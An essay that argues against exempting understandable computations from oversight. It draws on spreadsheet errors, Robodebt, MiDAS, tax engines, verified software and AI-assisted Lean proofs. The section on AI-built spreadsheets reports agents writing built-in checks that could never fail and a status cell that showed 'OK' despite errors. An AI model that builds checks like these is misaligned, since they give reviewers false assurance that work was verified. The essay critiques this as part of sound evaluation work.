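The main failure was in run transparency. The import procedure had worked on shorter files, and nobody saw that these particular runs were losing cases. The row limit was a publicly documented structural fact, much like the limit on Java's whole numbers, and in both cases a procedure became unsafe as the data grew. An official who reviewed the templates in the summer, using a typical file from that time, could have understood every step and approved them. Comparing the number of cases before and after each import would have caught the loss, but an exemption granted in advance cannot replace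 a check on every run.

### Cheap to correct, hard to prevent

Being able to understand the spreadsheet helped once Herndon and colleagues had the Reinhart and Rogoff file. The error had gone unnoticed for over three years, but they found it, recalculated the results and published a critique in 11 days. Anyone with the file could see which rows the formula skipped, extend the range and watch the average change. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the correction. They also checked every other cell and found a few blank ones that had shifted some figures by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

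The dispute also narrowed because outsiders could read the spreadsheet. Rogoff (2013) conceded the coding error but rejected much of the wider critique, and the two sides went on arguing about which years to include and how to weight countries. Informed people can disagree on those questions of economics, but no outsider could have separated them from the coding error without the spreadsheet.

So understandability made the error easy to correct but did not prevent it, and correction could begin only when someone other than the makers obtained the file. Reinhart and Rogoff sent theirs voluntarily. A rule that exempted understandable computations from disclosure or documentation could remove the access that makes them easy to correct. An error can also have effects that a late correction cannot undo. Governments had already debated their budgets with the wrong average available to them, and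 by the time the COVID-19 cases were found, some of the infected people's contacts had not been warned.

People can also lose the understanding that a spreadsheet depends on. Thorne and Collins describe the 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race that ran about 37 metres short because a spreadsheet gave the wrong starting position. Experienced staff had known how to correct for this, but they had left, and nobody had written the correction down. The spreadsheet was as readable as before, but it lacked a fact that its readers needed.

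Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Formula errors, typing slips and mistakes in moving data account for 71 of them. Another 32 fall into categories where every calculation may be right, such as leaks of hidden data. In 2022, a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants in rows that the sender could not see. The collection contains only failures that became public, so it cannot show how common failures are, but it does show that serious harm often came from ordinary workbooks. In Putney, officials announced a 2024 election total that was 6,558 votes short because of a spreadsheet fault. Thorne and Collins conclude that organizations should scrutinize spreadsheets according to the decisions that depend on them, rather than their size or complexity. The understanding threshold would instead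 exempt many of these workbooks because they are simple.

### Spreadsheets built by AI

AI agents can now build a complete workbook from written instructions, so a spreadsheet may be understandable even though no person has ever understood it. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave 101 financial tasks to 20 agents. To pass a task, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break at most a few of over 100 rules of good practice, such as keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the coding tool Codex, passed 16 percent of the tasks. That figure partly reflects strict layout rules. On numerical accuracy alone, the top agent got 59 percent of the medium and harder tasks fully right, and 45 percent of the hardest group. An earlier version of the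 benchmark, *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), found that performance fell sharply once tasks required more than a few chained calculations.

The strongest agents rarely made slips in building the spreadsheet. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85 percent of the incorrect workbooks were wrong because the agent had misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment. One agent used simple interest when the task called for the Canadian compound method. As with the commission formula, a reader who checked every formula in such a workbook but didn't go back to the instructions could find nothing wrong.

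On harder tasks, the agents often wrote long, nested formulas that are difficult to review, and some of the checks they built into the workbooks could never fail. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In another, by Grok 4.6, the overall status cell counted only checks marked "FAIL", so it could display "OK" even when a check had returned an error. A reader prone to automation bias might well see "OK" and stop reading.

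AI may do better at inspecting spreadsheets. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and two of OpenAI's models found 11. Panko's students, working alone on a different spreadsheet, found an average of 63 percent of the errors. However, many models missed obviously odd numbers, and several overlooked omissions, such as fixed costs missing from a profit formula. One spreadsheet is weak evidence, but if such tools prove reliable, they could lower the error rate well below what human readers achieve. That improvement would come from an extra check, which the threshold would not require for any spreadsheet that a person could understand.

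## Tax and benefit rule engines

Tax offices and benefit agencies rely on rule engines, software that applies explicit, human-written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases. Rule engines are in one way better candidates for the understanding threshold than spreadsheets, because anyone can compare a tax formula with the published statute. A reader of the commission formula had to know the company's policy to see that it was wrong. However, a wrong rule in a national engine can affect hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom can't easily afford the mistake.

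### From statute to code

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes parts of the law, such as income tax and family benefits, as "algorithms in disguise". These parts leave little to judgment, but they are hard to program because a statute usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions later. The paper's main example is Section 121 of the American tax code, which covers the profit from selling a home.

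Suppose a married couple makes a profit of $400,000 from selling their home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit if the sellers owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years. Someone who stopped reading there would conclude that none of it is taxable. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exemption to $250,000, so $150,000 becomes taxable. Paragraph (b)(2) raises the limit to $500,000 for many couples who file a joint return, which brings the taxable amount back to zero. Paragraph (b)(3) withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. If both spouses did, all $400,000 is taxable.

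Dates make this harder. A widow who sells their home within two years of her husband's death keeps the $500,000 limit if the couple met the conditions just before he died, so the program has to apply an earlier paragraph of the statute as of a past date. If the program counts in days, someone also has to decide how many days make "two years".

In French agencies, lawyers typically turn the statute into a written specification, and programmers turn that into code, often without going back to the statute. In Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers, programmers write the code for each paragraph of the statute directly beneath that paragraph. They can also write a general rule first and then attach exceptions, as the statute does. A computer-checked proof covers the core of Catala's translation into ordinary code.

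Catala's developers tested the language by using it to program the French family benefits, which required working through 27 articles of the social security code. Their results matched the official online simulator's in every case they compared. They then read the simulator's source code, which is only 365 lines long for this benefit, and found a missing exception. In France's overseas territories, the income cap does not apply to families with one child, but the code applied it anyway. Although the code was short and public, the error was found only when other people programmed the same law independently and compared the two versions. Cosmologists found the errors in CLASS and CAMB in much the same way.

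Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could check the code by reading it. They gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction to Section 121 and its Catala version. The researchers had reversed one comparison in the code, replacing ≤ with ≥. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the reversed sign, so the other five would have certified a wrong program. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour session, and the students were French and new to American tax law.

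### The French income tax engine

France has calculated its income tax since 1990 with an engine written in M, a language its tax administration created for the purpose. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) studies the 2018 version, which has about 92,000 lines. M has no unbounded loops, so every M program finishes, whereas it is unknown whether Antihydra does.

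Even so, the researchers needed over a year to work out exactly what M's instructions do. If a taxpayer leaves a box blank, M treats the value as undefined rather than zero, and a condition that depends on an undefined value makes the whole result undefined. They give a simplified example of a rule for a tax break. Families with more than two children get a fifth of the tax they owe, or a set minimum if that is larger, and all others get the minimum. The rule tests the number of children with this condition:

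CHILDRENCOUNT + 0 > 2

The "+ 0" turns a blank into a zero. Without it, a household that left the box blank would get an undefined tax break instead of the minimum one. To round a positive number, M adds 0.50005 rather than the usual 0.5 and then drops the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3 instead of 2. A person could know French tax law perfectly and still get these details wrong, because they are matters of structural transparency.

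The published code also left out 35,000 lines of C that ran the M rules several times for each taxpayer. The administration kept these lines secret because it feared that publishing them would expose security flaws. But it let the researchers read its code on site, and they built a replacement for the whole system, which the administration agreed to adopt.

The old engine did well in this examination. Lawyers build test households for it by hand every year, and the replacement reproduced the expected results in all 476 tests the researchers could use. Every test still passed when they recalculated it with much higher numerical precision. They also tested thousands of computer-generated households, and the bugs they reported from this were in their own replacement. These checks are good evidence for a system that handles a whole country's tax returns, but they don't prove that the rules match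 the law, since the tests cover a limited range of households and nobody has published an overall error rate. Outsiders needed a year to decipher the engine, so its reliability can hardly come from being easy to understand. The yearly tests, written by lawyers rather than by the programmers, are a more likely explanation.

### Comparing related taxpayers

Tests like these are expensive, because somebody has to work out the correct tax for each household. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, avoid this step. Metamorphic testing checks how two answers relate to each other, without requiring anyone to know either answer. For example, adding a word to a web search should not produce more results. For tax, one such relation covers two people, x and y, who differ only in age:

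if age(x) ≥ age(y), then F(x) ≥ F(y)

Here F is the person's tax refund, which is negative if they owe money. The researchers based this relation on the larger standard deduction that American tax law gives older people, and expected the older person never to do worse.

The researchers worked with tax and legal experts to draw up 16 relations for the 2020 tax year, then applied them to OpenTaxSolver, a free, open-source program. One relation concerned a credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Couples who filed jointly could not receive the credit in 2020 if their income was above $56,844, so claiming it should not have changed their tax. In the 2020 version, claiming it changed the tax in all of the more than 18,000 test pairs, because the program did not check the couple's income. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the equivalent test, so an official's review of the program in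 2019 would not have revealed the fault that appeared a year later. American courts hold taxpayers responsible for such errors, even when the software caused them.

The method can miss errors. It accepts a relation around each taxpayer after 90 passes in a row. If only 95 percent of related cases passed, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent. The run is therefore strong evidence that at least 95 percent of those cases pass, but an error that affects one case in 50 could easily go undetected. A program that is wrong in the same way for both taxpayers being compared can also pass every time.

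### Robodebt

The best-known failure of a benefit engine was not caused by code that was hard to understand. From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The system took a person's pay for the year from tax records, divided it equally across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they did not, the department demanded money back.

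Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses their job. For the other 13 fortnights, they claim benefit and truthfully report no income. The system divides their annual pay of A$26,000 by 26 and assesses them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by 0.5 × 900, or A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the person would owe 13 × 450, or A$5,850, although they had received exactly what the law allowed.

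Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year and hides it:

| | Earned per fortnight, first half | Earned per fortnight, second half | Reported in second half | Total for the year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job and reported honestly | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$26,000 | A$1,000 |
| Worked all year and hid it | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 | A$1,000 |

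The calculation uses only the last three columns, which are the same for both people, so both face the same accusation. The benefit depends on when a person earned the money. A yearly total does not contain that information, so more careful programming could not have recovered it.

Metamorphic testing could have exposed the problem. If someone's pay changes only in fortnights when they claimed no benefit, their debt should stay the same. Under Robodebt, raising the first person's pay from A$2,000 to A$3,000 in the first half of the year raises the average for every fortnight to A$1,500, which increases the debt. But the test's author would have needed to know that the law assesses income fortnight by fortnight.

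By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism" and found that averaging did not follow the income calculation method required by social security law and often gave wrong results. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

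The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that an earlier agreement was worth A$112 million and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the total debts the scheme raised. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive their tax-free payments before the end of 2026.

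Robodebt's central calculation, dividing annual income by 26, was easier to understand than the payroll formula, which has two pay rates. It passes Lipton's test of simulatability. The ten-timesheet test would not have caught the error, because a clerk who applied the same rule by hand would have calculated the same false debts.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that looked for fraudulent claims from October 2013 to August 2015. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and a state review of some of them found that the system was wrong 93 percent of the time. The Associated Press (2017) noted that the 93 percent figure applies to cases that the computer decided. The state auditor had earlier found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, but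 that is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, since people with a good defence are more likely to appeal.

Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Human involvement clearly did not prevent enough errors. It may have prevented some, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

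In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven would appear to have earned about $460 ($6,000 / 13) every week. The agency then treated the honest claim as fraud. Staff who follow a rule like this can check every figure without discovering that the rule is wrong.

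MiDAS also had a fault that no one could have found by studying the rule. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data import problem that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. This was a failure of run transparency, like England's missing COVID-19 cases.

### Whether policy or computation failed

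A defender of the threshold could reply that these were mostly failures of policy. Robodebt's software did what its makers intended, and even formal verification could have shown only that it matched its unlawful specification. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, similarly argues that the machine did not fail and that people misjudged what it could do. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) place more of the blame on the algorithm, but they too see ethical institutions and accountability as the remedy.

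The reply is right about the arithmetic, but that does not justify the threshold. A rule that exempts computations from oversight has to select the low-risk ones. If the harm comes from a computation's purpose or legal basis, knowing how it works is poor evidence that it is safe. Policy and computation are also hard to separate here. The division by 26 made the scheme unlawful. Recovering overpaid benefits is an ordinary aim, and the department could have pursued it lawfully by finding out what people had earned in each fortnight.

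The defender could narrow the exemption so that a simple calculation would escape technical checks but lawyers would still review its legal basis. This is more reasonable, and in Robodebt, skipping a check that the division was correct would have done no harm. But the lawyers would still have to see the formula, and the ministers approved Robodebt without seeing it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor advice that it was unlawful.

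### The checks an exemption could have removed

Australia had several checks that could have caught Robodebt, but for years none of them stopped it. Lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued. An exemption from oversight might therefore have made little difference.

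The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The reviewers' failure therefore can't be explained by the calculation being too hard for them or too simple to be worth their time. An exemption would have made such concealment easier, since officials could have said truthfully that a calculation this simple needed no outside review. The scheme also ended because of outside scrutiny. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, and that September the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

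How much of this the threshold would have removed depends on how a legislature wrote it. People could presumably still have gone to court, because an exemption from routine oversight does not abolish the right to appeal. But appeals come after the debt notice, and each person has to bring their own. The 2014 advice and the Ombudsman's inquiry were the checks that could have protected everyone at once, and those are the kind that an exemption is most likely to cut. (Whether today's AI laws would reach such an engine is doubtful anyway, since Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", as a lawyer put it in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.)

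The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more scrutiny of automated decisions, with no exception for simple ones. It asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit them, and to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The second proposal depends on experts being able to understand the rules, so it treats understanding as a reason for disclosure rather than exemption. An expert can quickly see what is wrong with dividing a year's pay by 26. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, warned about the averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

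## Verified software and machine-checked proofs

Robodebt's calculation was easy to understand but did great harm. Verified software is nearly the opposite case, because people have good reason to trust it even though nobody understands all of it. That reason is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program should do). The understanding threshold would keep such software under full oversight and exempt an ordinary payroll spreadsheet, even though there is much better evidence that the verified software works as specified.

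### Sorting three numbers

This program puts three numbers, a, b and c, in order:

1. if a > b, swap a and b
2. if b > c, swap b and c
3. if a > b, swap a and b

Given 3, 2, 1, the program produces 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. An obvious specification is that the program must end with a ≤ b ≤ c. A short proof shows that it does so for every possible input. Line 1 leaves the larger of the first two numbers in b, so line 2 leaves the largest of all three in c. Line 3 then puts the other two in order without changing c.

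But another three-line program also meets the specification:

1. set a to 0
2. set b to 0
3. set c to 0

A program that sets all three numbers to 0 always ends with 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, so it meets the specification, but it destroys the data. The specification doesn't require the output to hold the same items as the input. Requiring the same numbers to appear before and after would still be too loose, because a program could then turn 1, 1, 3 into 1, 3, 3. Each number has to appear equally often before and after. A program that sorts by swapping passes this stricter test, because a swap never adds or removes a number. No proof would have revealed the gap in the specification, so a person had to notice it.

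A formal proof spells out every step of such an argument in a language that a computer can read. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or whether anybody finds it illuminating. To trust the sorting program, a person needs to read the specification and trust the checker. This saves no effort for three lines of code, but it can save a lot when the program is long and its purpose is easy to state.

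A checker also catches steps that readers take for granted. An attempt to formally prove Bentley's binary search correct for 32-bit numbers would have failed at the faulty line.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the C code of a small kernel always follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof has 200,000 lines, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, and would fill about 3,500 printed pages by the estimate of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

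Klein wrote in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the kernel's proof was too large for any one member of the team to keep in their head, and far too large to check by hand with any confidence.

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had turned up 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144 that people had missed. Many were typing slips or misreadings of the specification. In one place the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether any device was waiting for attention, although most of the kernel had this right. Many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Skilled programmers had written the code from a very detailed design and could read every line of it, but they still made these mistakes, as people who build spreadsheets do.

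The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. It also left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. For some versions of the kernel, later proofs cover the machine instructions themselves, so they do not assume that the compiler is correct. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

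A proof applies only to the version of the software it describes. When the team added a large set of features to an early version of seL4, verifying it again took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time they had already spent. But if a programmer changes verified code in a way that breaks the proof, the checker rejects the proof, whereas an official whose understanding of a payroll program is a year out of date gets no similar warning.

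### Where testers found bugs

The seL4 figures come from its own developers, but outside testers have found the same pattern in other verified systems. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Around 2011, John Regehr and colleagues tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, by running each program through several compilers and comparing the results. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where code is rearranged to run faster, but found none in CompCert's middle stages after six years of processor time. They found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and some of the code it compiled was wrong without any warning.

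In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that each run across several networked computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols.

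The most recent case involves zlib, a widely used data compression library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break a verified version written in Lean. The verified code made no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tests exposed one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The tests also revealed inputs that could make the program unavailable, a failure the specification did not rule out.

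An inspector with a day to spend on one of these systems would therefore do better to read the specification and test the connecting code than to try to understand the verified part.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example of trust without understanding comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this function is the infinite sum

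ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need almost 12 years to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

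The next day Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles without errors, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. The checkers worked on a bare export of the proof because Lean source files can run programs and might in theory interfere with a check.

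People had to understand the statement, the axioms and the checker for this, but nobody had to understand why the hypothesis is true or what any particular file contributes.

### Reading the statement

The statement of the hypothesis is short:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

Even here, a reader has to read the statement carefully and trust the definition of ζ. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the statement excludes that point. Both the statement and the definition come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that put them there. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement long before Alpöge needed it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

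Other statements are harder to get right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The version looks correct but is false, because a, b and c can be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. If a slip made a statement too weak, as in the sorting example, the checker would accept a proof that didn't establish the intended result.

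Some statements are also long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A formal proof may also accompany a paper without proving its main result. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

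### Checking the axioms

A proof is no more reliable than its assumptions, and Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

That list matters because Lean can mark an invalid proof as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a short "proof" that exploited a function for extracting part of a text. When the part starts extremely far along, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The proof used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The axiom list revealed the problem because it contained a fourth entry,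 which allows Lean to rely on compiled code. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

### Checking the checker

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has had bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the file because it had a different bug, which the proof also happened to exploit.

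Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on separate checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Soon afterward, an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, and nanoda, a separate checker, caught all of them. Faults in the kernel had been rare for years, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the sudden run of them to AI models that are good at finding bugs. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a fault unless asked to.

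Breitner's own response was to have Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This is partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked that proof. The proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche go wrong. Breitner therefore produced a second version, con-ron, in another programming language with its own compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof is very unlikely to have got past these two, the official kernel and several checkers by other people.

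### A shorter proof and a human account

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the same proof in about 76,000 lines. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in 13 working days. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted it.

A person can read the lines of a proof without following the argument, and the theorem was certain before a full explanation in human terms existed. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page draft of 22 November derived the hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduced that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proved outright.

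### Whether people must be able to survey a proof

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether an argument that only a computer can check counts as a proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to work through more cases than people could check. Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go over it and see that it holds. He compared relying on the computer to accepting a theorem because a genius named Simon says it is true. Simon may well be reliable, but the evidence for that comes from experience, so the theorem would rest partly on an experiment.

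De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program, so its errors would go unnoticed. They also expected the specifications of real systems to be long and incomplete.

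Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. On that view, a better way of checking proofs does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations they trusted for partly empirical reasons.

Later experience mostly supports these replies. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that formalized it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), they verified and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof", and it needed only minor corrections. Checking the proof in Lean settled doubts that Scholze's own understanding had not. The social process that De Millo and colleagues valued has also survived, but its focus has shifted to shared libraries and checkers. Hales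 (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts more than 700 contributors to the library Mathlib, and many people now read its definitions, build rival checkers and try to break them.

Their worry about specifications has held up better. The seL4 specification has 4,900 lines, and three of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. Tymoczko was also right that an unsurveyable proof lacks something. Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalize the same theorem, compiled it and ran the standard checks. He still thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. An explanation matters less to a regulator who only needs to know that a kernel will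 not crash than to mathematicians, who want ideas they can use elsewhere.

### Understanding the specification instead of the program

Klein concluded that when a system has a machine-checked proof, the authorities that certify it need to examine only the specification, with the properties it guarantees, and the model of how C behaves. They can reuse the model for many certifications. People still have to understand the specification and the model, but no longer the kernel's code or the 200,000 lines of proof.

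A regulator could rewrite the threshold to waive code review for any program with an understandable specification and a proof that independent checkers accept. The regulator could decide before the program goes into use, and two inspectors who ran the same checkers on the same file would get the same result. Paperwork alone would not be enough, because a false proof would have to pass the checkers as well as convince the reader. Someone other than the maker would still have to oversee the program by reading the specification, inspecting the axioms and running the checks, but for a large program this may take far less expert time than reading the code.

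Having a person read the specification would not have stopped Robodebt unless that person knew social security law. A proof about a program does not cover the data it receives. A verified payroll program would still pay someone for a mistyped 450 hours unless its specification required it to reject such an entry. Hardware faults can also corrupt verified software.

The method also works only if someone can write the specification. People can state the rules for sorting, tax and memory protection exactly. Nobody has a formula for an honest answer or good medical advice, so there is no precise specification to verify a language model against for much of what people ask it to do.

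## Neural networks, from toy models to frontier systems

Most of what a language model does has no specification, so a regulator who wanted to exempt one would have to rely on people understanding the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. How large a network researchers have fully explained depends on the standard they use. One group with a strict standard says the largest network it has fully explained has 32 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A well-known paper with a looser standard describes a network with more than 200,000 parameters as fully reverse-engineered. Commercial language models have billions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, states that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their systems learn.

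### Addition on a circle

The network with more than 200,000 parameters is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorized those pairs and failed on the others, but with much more training it became almost perfect on all the pairs.

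Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles, much as a clock does. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it scores every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its highest value.

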